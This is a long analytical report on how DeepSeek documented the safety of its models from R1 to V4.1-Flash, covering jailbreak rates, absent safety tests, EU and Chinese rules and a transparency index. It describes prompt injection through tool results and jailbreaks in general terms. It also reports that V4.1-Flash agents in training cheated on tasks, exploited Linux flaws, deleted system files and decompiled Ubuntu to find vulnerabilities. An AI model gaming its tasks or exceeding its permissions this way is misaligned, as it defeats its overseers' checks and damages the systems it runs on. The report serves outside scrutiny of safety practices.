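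DeepSeek attributes the poor HarmBench result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 failed to refuse. Those questions probably explain only part of the result. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's standard text prompts, so if DeepSeek used the standard mix, failing every copyright prompt would account for 25 of the 65 percentage points R1 lost. The filter also recovered 54 of those points, although none of its 11 standards mentions copyright. One does require compliance with the law, which might cover some of these cases. DeepSeek could settle this by publishing the score for each category.

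R1 averages 95.0% across the six benchmarks with the filter and 85.9% without it. These averages make the problem look smaller because DeepSeek gives separate unfiltered scores only for HarmBench and reuses the same scores for the other five.

DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 categories. A version of GPT-4o labelled each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. DeepSeek reports that these labels agreed with human judgments in more than 95% of the cases it sampled. For the jailbreak test, it randomly combined the same questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

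| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| V3, no filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
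| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Without the filter, R1 gave the highest share of unsafe answers to direct questions, and jailbreaks more than tripled that share. With the filter, the share was lower for jailbreaks than for direct questions, but only because the system blocked almost nine in ten exchanges.

DeepSeek says open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk control system. The unfiltered V3 and R1 both lack one, so its absence doesn't explain why R1 did so much worse than V3. The explanation also doesn't fit Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, which gave unsafe answers about as often as GPT-4o. Most of R1's result must come from something specific to R1, and the obvious candidate is its post-training, since R1 and V3 share a base model.

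DeepSeek writes that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, but this conclusion applies only to its own service, which uses a filter. With the filter, 6.6% of R1's answers to these questions were unsafe, compared with 28.9% without it, which was the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek then translated the test into 50 languages, using only a sample of the questions for the less common ones. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, compared with 88.3% for Claude and 75.2% for GPT-4o. Without the filter, R1 scored at least 60% in every language, so DeepSeek concludes that it has no obvious weak spot. However, the scoring is generous to models that often refuse. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than unfiltered R1 or GPT-4o.

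DeepSeek describes R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions and the 50-language test, but not true for jailbreaks, where R1's unsafe rate was 85.9% and GPT-4o's was 30.4%. The comparison is also between R1's weights alone and a commercial service, since DeepSeek's results for other companies' models include any filters those companies use.

The report candidly includes results that make DeepSeek's own model look bad, but it covers only part of the risk. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, about a published critique of the *Nature* article, lists "limited safety evaluations" among the study's problems and proposes independent auditing. DeepSeek measured whether R1 gave unsafe answers, but not how much those answers would help someone carry out an attack. It also didn't test whether R1 stayed safe after fine-tuning,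 though the *Nature* article identifies fine-tuning as a danger.

### What the documents for V3.1 to V3.2 contain

The benchmark tables for V3.1, Terminus and V3.2-Exp include no safety tests, and the V3.2-Exp paper gives no results for the alignment training it mentions.

The fuller report on V3.2, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, doesn't add much. DeepSeek says that it combined "reasoning, agent, and human alignment training" in one stage and that the specialist models supplied some of the human alignment data, but it doesn't define human alignment. The term could cover refusing harmful requests, or it could just mean giving answers that people find useful and well written.

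V3.2 probably had some safety training, since R1 did. For R1, DeepSeek described a separate reward model for safety and gave the size of that model's dataset. For general tasks in V3.2, however, it describes only a reward model that scores responses against criteria written for each prompt, and it doesn't say whether any of those criteria concern harm. The list of specialist models includes none for safety.

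The main results table in the V3.2 report has 19 scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding, search and tool use, and none for safety. The report also compares Terminus and V3.2-Exp on ChatbotArena, but this reflects only which answers users prefer, so a model can do well there while complying with dangerous requests.

DeepSeek lists three limitations of V3.2:

- It knows less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it.
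- It often needs more tokens to match their quality.
- It is worse at complex tasks.

All three are about performance. The report has no equivalent of the R1 article's ethics statement, published less than three months earlier, and doesn't repeat the advice to put a filter around the model. It credits 24 people under "Business & Compliance" but doesn't describe their work, so the list doesn't show whether anyone tested the model for safety.

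### Tests with no published results

The simplest missing test is the one DeepSeek had already run on R1. It measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. V3.2 would need this test in both its reasoning and direct modes, because DeepSeek used different models to write the training examples for each mode. Speciale, the variant trained only on reasoning data, would need a separate test.

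A second test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads through its tools. When V3.2 searches the web or opens a file, the text it finds becomes part of its input. A web page might contain instructions to send the user's private data somewhere or to change the code the model is writing, even if the user has done nothing wrong. To test for this, a developer plants such instructions in tool results and counts how often the model follows them.

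Some details in the V3.2 report make this a practical concern. Search accounts for more than half of the agent tasks DeepSeek used in training. V3.2 also keeps its reasoning between tool calls until the user sends a new message, so an instruction that influences the reasoning early on could affect many later steps. DeepSeek notes that some agent software, such as Roo Code, passes tool results to the model as if they were user messages. It recommends the direct mode for such software because the reasoning mode may not work as well. Passing tool results this way also removes a label that could help the model distinguish a user's request from text on a web page.

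The filter DeepSeek described for R1 would be little help against prompt injection, because it searches for keywords in the user's message and the harmful text is elsewhere. DeepSeek may have changed the filter since then, but the V3.2 report doesn't mention a filter.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. A model can refuse every such request and still have the knowledge, which retraining could expose. Evaluators therefore ask expert-level biology questions or have the model try to find and exploit flaws in practice systems. DeepSeek has published no such results for R1 or any of the later models.

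DeepSeek's ordinary benchmarks suggest that the missing safety information matters more for the later models, though they can't replace it. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and V3.2 scored 73.1%, but part of the difference may come from the testing set-up. Better programming skill could make a model more useful for cyberattacks as well as repairs, though this test doesn't measure how much.

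The fourth missing test measures safety after fine-tuning. The tester retrains a copy of the model on harmful examples, or on ordinary ones that happen to weaken its refusals, then repeats the other tests. This shows roughly what a determined user could do with the downloaded model. Developers of closed models can monitor or block fine-tuning on their own servers, but DeepSeek cannot do either once someone has copied the weights.

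Outsiders can run all these tests on open weights, and some have. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, for example, reports security shortcomings. But outside tests usually come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

### Why R1's results don't apply to V3.2

V3.2 and R1 both descend from the V3 base model, but that does not mean they are about equally safe. V3 and R1 share that base too, and in DeepSeek's own tests R1 was far more vulnerable to jailbreaks than V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1's reasoning, also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

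V3.2 differs more from R1 than R1 did from V3. DeepSeek trained the base model on about 1.8 trillion more tokens, then used a new kind of post-training with specialist models and thousands of reinforcement learning steps. V3.2 can also use tools. In the R1 article, Guo and colleagues state that R1 could not use search engines or calculators, so none of its safety results cover tool use.

These changes could have made V3.2 safer or less safe. DeepSeek had learned from R1's results that jailbreaks were a serious weakness, and it had time to work on them before December. It may have succeeded, but R1's figures can't show whether V3.2 has the same weakness.

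### DeepSeek's claims about internal testing

DeepSeek says on its undated policy page about training methods that its measures include safety assessments, red teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) and an internal risk management system. It also says that it builds "specialized safety data" for post-training.

The statement covers DeepSeek's models in general and doesn't specify any model or test, who did the red teaming, what they found, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. The same page's claim about comprehensive technical reports is loose, which is a reason to want details about the testing, but not to think the testing claim is false.

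The R1 report gives the claim some support. It shows that by September 2025 DeepSeek had written its own questions to monitor its model's overall safety and could mark the answers automatically. Running the 1,120 questions through V3.2 would have cost very little compared with training it, and DeepSeek may well have done this and not published the results. Chinese requirements for assessments before a public launch may also have led to some testing.

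One press report describes tests for more serious risks. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for "frontier risks", including dangers to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek did not publish the results, and requests for comment were unsuccessful.

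This is weak evidence that any particular release was evaluated. The article gives no scope or date for the evaluation, so the model tested could have been R1, V3.1 or one still in development. The article also doesn't establish that the evaluation covered biological or cyber capabilities. Still, it is harder to claim, given this report, that DeepSeek never looks at such risks.

### The criticism of the V3.2 release

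The lack of safety information drew sharp criticism when V3.2 came out. David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, wrote a mock conversation in which someone keeps asking whether the model has had any safety testing and hears only that it is a good model. He pointed out that the model card doesn't mention misuse or safety.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Manheim in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* and makes the same complaint about the technical report. He found no safety testing in it and no explanation of why DeepSeek thought none was necessary. He considers this especially irresponsible because nobody can undo an open release and DeepSeek claimed GPT-5-level performance.

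Mowshowitz is right that DeepSeek published no safety test results for V3.2. The report comes closest to the subject in its references to human alignment, which don't describe how the model handles dangerous requests. But calling the company reckless rather than secretive would require evidence that it released the model untested, which the documents can't provide.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog replies that companies and their critics in the United States debate the risks of AI in public, while the Chinese authorities prefer to deal with such matters privately. The commenter concludes that a Chinese company that did a lot of safety work would probably keep it secret. Chang and Hsiao's article fits this account, since it attributes companies' silence about AI risks to Beijing's caution.

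This is the best available reply, but DeepSeek's own conduct partly contradicts it. Less than three months before V3.2, the company published a long safety report on R1 that included the model's very poor jailbreak results, so political caution evidently didn't prevent that disclosure. Caution might still explain silence about weapons or social stability, which are more sensitive than a public benchmark score. Even if secrecy was the reason for the silence, a hospital or software company deciding whether to use V3.2 has no more information than if DeepSeek had run no tests.

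Another commenter argues that current models aren't particularly dangerous, apart from "mundane threats" such as helping hackers. Mowshowitz's view of V3.2 partly supports this, because he thinks the model is not at the frontier and performs worse in practice than its benchmarks suggest, and a weaker model probably does less harm. But a capability test would measure how much the model helps hackers, and the commenter offers no such measurement. DeepSeek published no evidence on whether the risk was small enough to ignore.

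### OpenAI's card for gpt-oss

OpenAI had shown four months earlier what a safety document for open weights could include. In August 2025, it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a document that it called a model card but that served as a system card. The document reported how the models handled prohibited requests, jailbreaks, and conflicts between a user's instructions and the developer's. The tests of conflicting instructions are related to prompt injection, but they don't fully test how the models handle instructions hidden in tool results.

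OpenAI also fine-tuned one copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and tested both. Neither reached the "High" level that OpenAI's safety policy sets for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI compared the biology results with those of existing open models and concluded that releasing its model would not greatly advance what people could do with open models.

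OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold for this comparison, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the models. The result doesn't imply that V3.2 would have done worse. But OpenAI gave outsiders a specific claim to dispute and a method they could examine and try to repeat on the public weights.

The card is also evidence that a developer can assess open weights even though it can't control what users do with them. OpenAI treated that lack of control as the reason to test a modified model. It also warned that developers might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. DeepSeek had given similar advice for R1.

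DeepSeek disclosed more about its training methods than OpenAI did. It published equations for V3.2's reinforcement learning and explained how it made the agent tasks, while OpenAI described gpt-oss's reinforcement learning only briefly.

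## Legal duties, pledges and the documents of 2026

When DeepSeek released V3.1 and V3.2, neither China nor the European Union clearly required it to publish safety test results for them. Chinese regulators require safety assessments of public chatbots but do not publish the results. In 2026 DeepSeek opened a transparency page with short files on V3.2 and its successor, V4, and wrote two long reports on the V4 family. These documents add much more about training methods than about computing or safety.

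### Chinese rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures clearly cover DeepSeek's chatbot, but it is less clear whether they cover its downloadable weights, because they regulate services and have no separate rule for a company that posts a model for others to run.

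A technical standard describes the assessment. Under the 2024 version, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, a provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The provider tests the model on 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. Other question sets are used to test whether the model refuses what it should and answers harmless requests. The provider is supposed to repeat the assessment after an important update.

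If DeepSeek followed the standard, it tested at least some of the 2025 releases for harmful output and kept the results private. The standard doesn't define "important", so it is hard to say which releases needed a new test. The 31 risks are mostly about political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass without anyone finding out whether it can help make a biological weapon.

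China's regulator publishes lists of approved services with the provider's name, the region and the filing date, but no test scores. During an inspection, it can require a provider to explain the source, size and types of its training data, information that outside researchers lack.

The standard does require chatbot providers to tell users about the service's limitations and give them a summary of the models and algorithms. DeepSeek's policy page on training methods covers these subjects in general terms. DeepSeek says there that its purpose is to protect users' "right to know and control", and it doesn't cite a particular regulation.

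Since 1 September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated content with visible notices and hidden marks in a file's metadata. These rules concern a model's output, so DeepSeek could follow them fully without disclosing anything about training or tests. DeepSeek reports on the policy page that it places warnings on its welcome page, after generated text and at the bottom of the chat window as a precaution against hallucinations. People who run the weights themselves have to add their own labels.

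### The December 2024 commitments

In the month it released V3, DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and support research on the risks of advanced AI. On transparency, they promised to disclose how they manage safety and to explain their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limits.

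The R1 safety report of September 2025 is a good example of what the pledge describes. The V3.2 report covers the model's abilities and some of its limits but doesn't describe how DeepSeek managed safety. This omission falls short of the pledge's aim, though it isn't a clear breach. The commitments don't require a document for each model, and they have no deadlines or penalties.

### What the EU requires

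The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, including those from companies based elsewhere that place a model on the EU market. It gives providers four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on training, testing, evaluation results, computing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, on request.
2. Give information to companies that build products on the model.
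3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content, using an official template.

Only the fourth duty requires publication. The template covers the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most crawled text, which is close to the information about data composition missing from DeepSeek's reports.

Open models are exempt from the first two duties if anyone may use, change and share them, and if the developer publishes the weights and basic information on architecture and usage. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models appear to qualify. DeepSeek still needs a copyright policy and a training summary for them.

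The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. V3.2 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% of the threshold.

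Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek released V3.1 and V3.2 after the 2025 cutoff, but the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. On that reading, V3.1 and V3.2 are versions of V3, a model from December 2024, and DeepSeek could claim the 2027 deadline for them. It can't make the same argument for V4, which had its own pre-training run.

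The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

In July 2025 independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. DeepSeek was not on the first list of signatories, published that August. The code includes a Model Documentation Form for the first two duties. Signatories don't have to publish the completed form, and some of its fields are only for regulators.

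### The transparency page and its two files

On 27 April 2026, DeepSeek's *Transparency* page listed two models, V4 and V3.2. DeepSeek described them as its "released models" but left out V3, R1 and all five updates between March and September 2025. The page provided a name, a release date, a technical report and a model card for each listed model.

The "model cards" here are documentation PDFs, separate from the cards on Hugging Face. DeepSeek dates the V3.2 file 17 April 2026, four and a half months after the model's release, but lists its latest update as 6 January 2026. DeepSeek (2026) published the V4 file on 27 April, three days after that model's release, and lists its latest update as 24 April. Because the update date comes before the publication date in both files, "updated" may mean the day DeepSeek finished the text. If so, the V3.2 file was ready more than three months before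 it was published.

Many of the headings are the same as in the EU form, some of them word for word. The table compares the fields.

| Field in the EU form | V3.2 file | V4 file |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name | "DeepSeek AI" | "DeepSeek AI", labelled "Model Provider" |
| Model name | DeepSeek V3.2 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash |
| Proof of authenticity | No field | No field |
| Release date | 1 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
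| EU release date | No field | No field |
| Models it was built from | "N/A" | "N/A" |
| Architecture | Same as V3.2-Exp; adds sparse attention to Terminus | Mixture of experts with three main changes |
| Design specifications | No field | No field |
| Types and limits of input and output | Text; 128,000 tokens | Text; 1 million tokens; three reasoning modes |
| Total size | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active | Pro: 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active; Flash: 285 billion, 13 billion active |
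| Distribution channels | Download and API | Download and API |
| Licence | MIT | MIT |
| Acceptable use policy | Terms of service for the API; MIT License for the weights | Same |
| Intended uses | Everyday questions and general agent tasks | Same wording |
| Suitable types of AI system | No field | No field |
| Technical means of integration | Refers to API documents and model card | Same |
| Hardware and software | Refers to model card | Same |
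| Training process and reasons for design choices | No field | No field; optimizer named under architecture |
| Training data: type, origin, amount, selection and checks | One general statement | Same statement |
| Training time and computing | No field | No field |
| Energy use | No field | No field |

Neither file has a field for evaluation results or safety, and neither does the EU form, so someone could copy the whole form and still leave out every safety test. The code covers safety in a separate chapter for models with systemic risk.

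The fields DeepSeek included are close to what the Act requires providers to give companies that build on their models: architecture, licence, intended use, technical integration and the type and origin of the data. The missing fields on training, computing and energy are mainly for regulators. DeepSeek may have a fuller version that it hasn't published. The matching headings suggest that it worked from the EU form, but it doesn't mention the form or the AI Act in either file and gives no reason for publishing them.

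Some answers are weak. DeepSeek gives its legal name as "DeepSeek AI" in the V3.2 file, while its policy page gives the full company name, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. The "N/A" for earlier models is odd because, a page later, DeepSeek says it made V3.2 by continuing to train V3.1-Terminus. The answer makes sense only if DeepSeek counts the whole V3 line as one model. The 285 billion parameters listed for V4-Flash should probably be 284 billion, the number in V4's technical report, Hugging Face card and release note.

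The entry for acceptable use has a more serious gap. Users of DeepSeek's API have to follow its terms of service, but for the weights DeepSeek names only the MIT License, which doesn't prohibit any use. The company therefore has no use policy for people who run the weights themselves, whom it can't monitor.

The statement on data is the same in both files, although DeepSeek trained V4 on more than twice as much text as V3. The statement names no dataset, website or supplier and gives no amounts of data. DeepSeek took most of the wording from its policy page but left out the parts on filtering harmful material, the right to opt out and the "specialized safety data" used in post-training, so the files contain even less about safety than that older page.

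This statement isn't detailed enough to serve as the training summary that the EU requires. DeepSeek has therefore published the kind of documentation that open models are exempt from providing, but neither file contains the summary that open models still need. DeepSeek may have published one elsewhere. V3.2 may not need a summary until 2027, but V4 needed one from the day it was released.

### The V4 report

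When DeepSeek released preview versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash on 24 April 2026, its release note linked to the weights and a full technical report (DeepSeek, 2026).

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes pre-training in much more detail than the V3.2 report. DeepSeek names two optimizers (it named none for V3.2), says which parameters each updates and gives their settings. It also gives the peak and final learning rates, the largest batch sizes and the stages in which it lengthened the training sequences from 4,000 tokens to 1 million. V4-Flash used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens, and DeepSeek switched to sparse attention once sequences reached 64,000 tokens. The report omits a few quantities, such as how many tokens DeepSeek used at each length.

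DeepSeek also writes openly about problems. While training both V4 models, it ran into sudden jumps in the training error, which it traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. DeepSeek found two remedies: capping the extreme values, and using an older copy of the network's parameters to choose the experts while using the current parameters for everything else. It calls the second remedy Anticipatory Routing and turns it on only after a jump, because the method slows training by about 20%. The company admits that it doesn't fully understand why these remedies work.

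Post-training again starts with specialist models trained with GRPO, but DeepSeek now combines them through on-policy distillation instead of the single reinforcement learning stage used for V3.2. In on-policy distillation, the final model writes its own answers and learns to assign each next token the probability that the relevant specialist would have given it.

The account of the data is a little better than before. DeepSeek started from V3's data and added more languages, agent data and long documents, with priority for scientific papers and technical reports. That description is more specific than the "additional long documents" on the V3.1 card. DeepSeek also removed mass-produced web text written by machines or from templates. The report divides the corpus into mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material, but gives no percentages and names no sources.

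DeepSeek still discloses less about computing than it did in the V3 report, which gave the model's GPU-hours in its introduction. The V4 report's introduction gives only token counts, 33 trillion for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash, and its section on training settings has no GPU-hours either.

The missing figure matters more for V4-Pro than for any earlier DeepSeek model. The usual formula of six operations per active parameter and token gives

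$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

for pre-training. Another 3% would take V4-Pro over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Long-text attention and post-training come on top of this figure, and for V3.2 DeepSeek budgeted more than 10% of the pre-training cost for post-training alone. V4-Pro is therefore probably above the threshold, though only DeepSeek has the exact number. V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ by the same formula, is not close.

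If V4-Pro crossed the threshold, it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and DeepSeek had to notify the Commission. Unless DeepSeek successfully contested the presumption, it would lose the open-source exemption and have to document computing, energy use and safety tests. Regulators would receive this information, but the public might see little of it. DeepSeek doesn't mention the threshold or a notification in the V4 file.

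V4's documents look much like V3.2's on safety. The report's table of contents lists sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents, but none on safety. The main comparison on the V4-Pro card sets the model against five competitors on 22 benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, long texts and agent tasks. None of them measures harmful answers or resistance to jailbreaks.

### V4.1-Flash

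DeepSeek released its next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with the model on 10 September. V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, takes images as well as text and has 552 billion parameters in its main network. The report describes the training schedule more exactly than V4's report did. DeepSeek kept the learning rate at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ until the model had processed 28 trillion tokens, lowered it to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ by 40 trillion and held it there until training ended at 45 trillion. It extended the input length to 1 million tokens at 34 trillion.

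The report also describes only subtracting the mean to compute advantages for V4.1-Flash, which suggests that DeepSeek deliberately dropped the standard deviation from GRPO's advantage formula in V3.2.

Other reinforcement learning details follow the V3.2 pattern. DeepSeek gives a formula for how strongly it penalises long answers at each level of "reasoning effort", but the section doesn't include values for the constants. DeepSeek also says it used more than 40 teacher models in the final stage, but doesn't list them in that section.

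DeepSeek reports that the corpus has seven text-only tokens for every token of mixed text and images, the first such ratio it has published for pre-training since V3. Its web crawler had favoured pages with little but text, so DeepSeek restarted it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of the corpus came from Common Crawl, and it names no websites or publishers in the passage on text data.

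DeepSeek now draws some post-training tasks from real use. It asked employees and outside partners to work with its latest model and, if they wished, send back their sessions and complaints. It then recreated the situations in which the model had failed and trained on them. For V3.2, it had said its agent prompts did not come from actual user interactions. The new account covers volunteers and doesn't explain what happens to ordinary customers' conversations.

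The amount of compute used to train V4.1-Flash remains unclear. DeepSeek gives no GPU-hour total alongside the training settings. The formula used for V4-Pro gives about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if all 16 billion parameters active during text generation were also active in training.

The report does contain some kinds of safety-relevant information that the V3.2 report lacks. DeepSeek writes that during reinforcement learning its agents frequently tried to cheat or accidentally crashed their environments. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in Linux components or obtained answers through a server that supplied software packages, and others deleted essential system files. DeepSeek responded by restricting each agent's permissions and network access and counting a crash as a failed attempt.

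This is useful evidence of what such agents do under pressure to score well, and DeepSeek did not have to include it. But it leaves out how often each behaviour occurred and whether the finished model still does these things. In later tests the model still looked for ways around the task, for example by decompiling core parts of Ubuntu Linux to find vulnerabilities.

DeepSeek also published scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which test tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

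| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 76.7 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 84.5 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 74.3 |
| ExploitGym | 1.8 | 5.4 | 15.3 | 33.7 |

These scores are the closest thing to dangerous-capability results in DeepSeek's reports since V3. On ExploitGym, V4.1-Flash scored more than eight times as high as V4-Flash. The CyberGym score may be somewhat inflated, because the model decompiled Ubuntu packages in that test. DeepSeek presents the scores as a record for open models, notes that the skills can be used for attack as well as defence, and asks people to use them responsibly. It sets no level at which it would withhold a model and doesn't discuss how it decided that releasing the weights was safe.

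The scores don't show how often the model would refuse to attack a system. DeepSeek's limitations section doesn't address this either. It discusses the risk that the new memory-saving methods could make answers less accurate in unusual cases.

### Updates to V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek has also continued to release dated updates between its larger reports. It updated V4-Flash on 31 July 2026 and V4-Pro on 13 August. In the August release note, DeepSeek (2026) announces the full launch of V4-Pro, starting with its better agent performance and adjustable reasoning effort. NVIDIA (2026) lists the V4 report, which describes the April preview, as technical background for the August version.

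In November 2026, the newest release on DeepSeek's news list was V4.1-Flash-1017, dated 17 October. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*, DeepSeek called it a minor update and described the improvements in a technical report on Hugging Face. IT之家's Chinese news report *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* adds that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning based on the model's own feedback to make the model better at building whole software projects. The article reprints 11 benchmark results, none for cybersecurity or safety.

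These changes also affect customers who never download the models. When V4.1-Flash came out, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all API requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. A company that had chosen V4-Pro based on its documents would then be using a model with a different architecture, different training data and higher scores on all three cybersecurity tests, even without changing its own software.

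## Outside ratings and independent safety tests

Outsiders have scored what DeepSeek publishes and tested its models. The company scored 32 out of 100 on a transparency index in 2025 and received an F for its safety practices in 2026. In US government tests from September 2025, one of its models complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak. The transparency index doesn't test how models behave, so a low score on it doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

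### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing and methods; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

Each indicator has written criteria and an example of a sufficient answer. To earn the point for data size, a company has to report the amount to at least one significant figure. For the risk evaluation point, it has to test the model before release for most of the risks it lists and publish numerical results at release.

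Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They settled the other 138 cases by discussion, then sent each company its draft scores. Scores then rose by almost ten points on average, mostly because companies corrected or added information.

Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, but DeepSeek did not. The team compiled DeepSeek's report from public documents with the help of an AI search agent, and a Chinese speaker did an extra search. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so DeepSeek might have scored higher if it had done the same.

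### DeepSeek's score

DeepSeek scored 32 points in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), below the average of 41, and placed eighth of 13 companies. The index assessed R1, DeepSeek's flagship model in May 2025.

| Area | DeepSeek's points | DeepSeek's share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 2 of 12 | 17% | 31% |
| Data properties | 1 of 5 | 20% | 15% |
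| Compute | 4 of 9 | 44% | 26% |
| Risks | 1 of 5 | 20% | 32% |
| Mitigations in the model | 1 of 5 | 20% | 37% |
| Mitigations for products and customers | 0 of 5 | 0% | 75% |
| Monitoring after release | 0 of 7 | 0% | 43% |

DeepSeek also earned two of three points for data processing, bringing its total for data to five out of 20. It got those five for explaining which models wrote synthetic examples and why, describing its processing methods and their purpose, and publishing the amount of data. It got no points for the sources of public, licensed or human-written data, and it did not name its web crawler. Stanford CRFM found an unanswered question about the crawler's name on one of DeepSeek's GitHub pages.

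Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

Compute was one of DeepSeek's better areas, and only IBM and Writer scored higher in it. DeepSeek earned four points, for disclosing training time, hardware, who owned the hardware and how it divided computing between stages. All four depend on what it published for V3 and R1, so they don't measure how well it documented its later models.

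On risks, DeepSeek earned a point for listing the dangers it considers, such as privacy violations and discrimination. On mitigations, it earned one for saying that it used reinforcement learning to make R1 less harmful. It earned no points for test results, outside testers or the effect of its safety training. Such omissions were common among the 13 developers. Twelve published capability tests, but only four published risk tests when they released their models.

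Some of the zeros are debatable. Stanford CRFM states that DeepSeek provided no information about risk evaluations, but the supplement it cites for R1's training hours also contains DeepSeek's safety tests. The zero for risk evaluation is still correct under the index's rules because DeepSeek didn't publish those results with the model.

The zero for protecting DeepSeek's own products is harder to defend. The criteria require a clear statement of methods, such as a content filter. DeepSeek had described R1's filter and printed the filter's prompt in the same supplement. It had also advised other developers to build something similar, which arguably deserved another point. With both points, DeepSeek would have scored 34 and still come eighth, one point behind OpenAI.

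The index also gives every indicator the same weight, so DeepSeek earned as much credit for banning users under sanctions as it would have for publishing safety tests with R1. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the index's concepts may be US-centric and that Chinese companies may work with their government on oversight in other ways.

### What V3.2 would score

An unofficial rescoring of V3.2 using the index's criteria gives it between 24 and 30 points. The rescoring covers V3.2's own documents and DeepSeek's policies for all its models. The index team might well decide some of the points differently.

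| Result for V3.2 | Points | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Probably kept | 24 | Five on data; training stages and their objectives; architecture and open weights; capability tests; list of risks; terms of use and others |
| Doubtful | 6 | Owner of the hardware; division of computing; safety mitigations; intended model behaviour; plans for future models; number format used in the API |
| Lost | 2 | Training time; training hardware |

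The reasons for the two losses are fairly clear. For R1, the scorers could add its training hours to V3's to get a total for the whole process. Nobody can calculate that total for V3.2, because DeepSeek published no hours for the continued pre-training of V3.1 and V3.2 or for V3.2's post-training. The criteria also give no credit for hardware if a developer names the chips it usually uses but doesn't identify the ones it used for the model in question.

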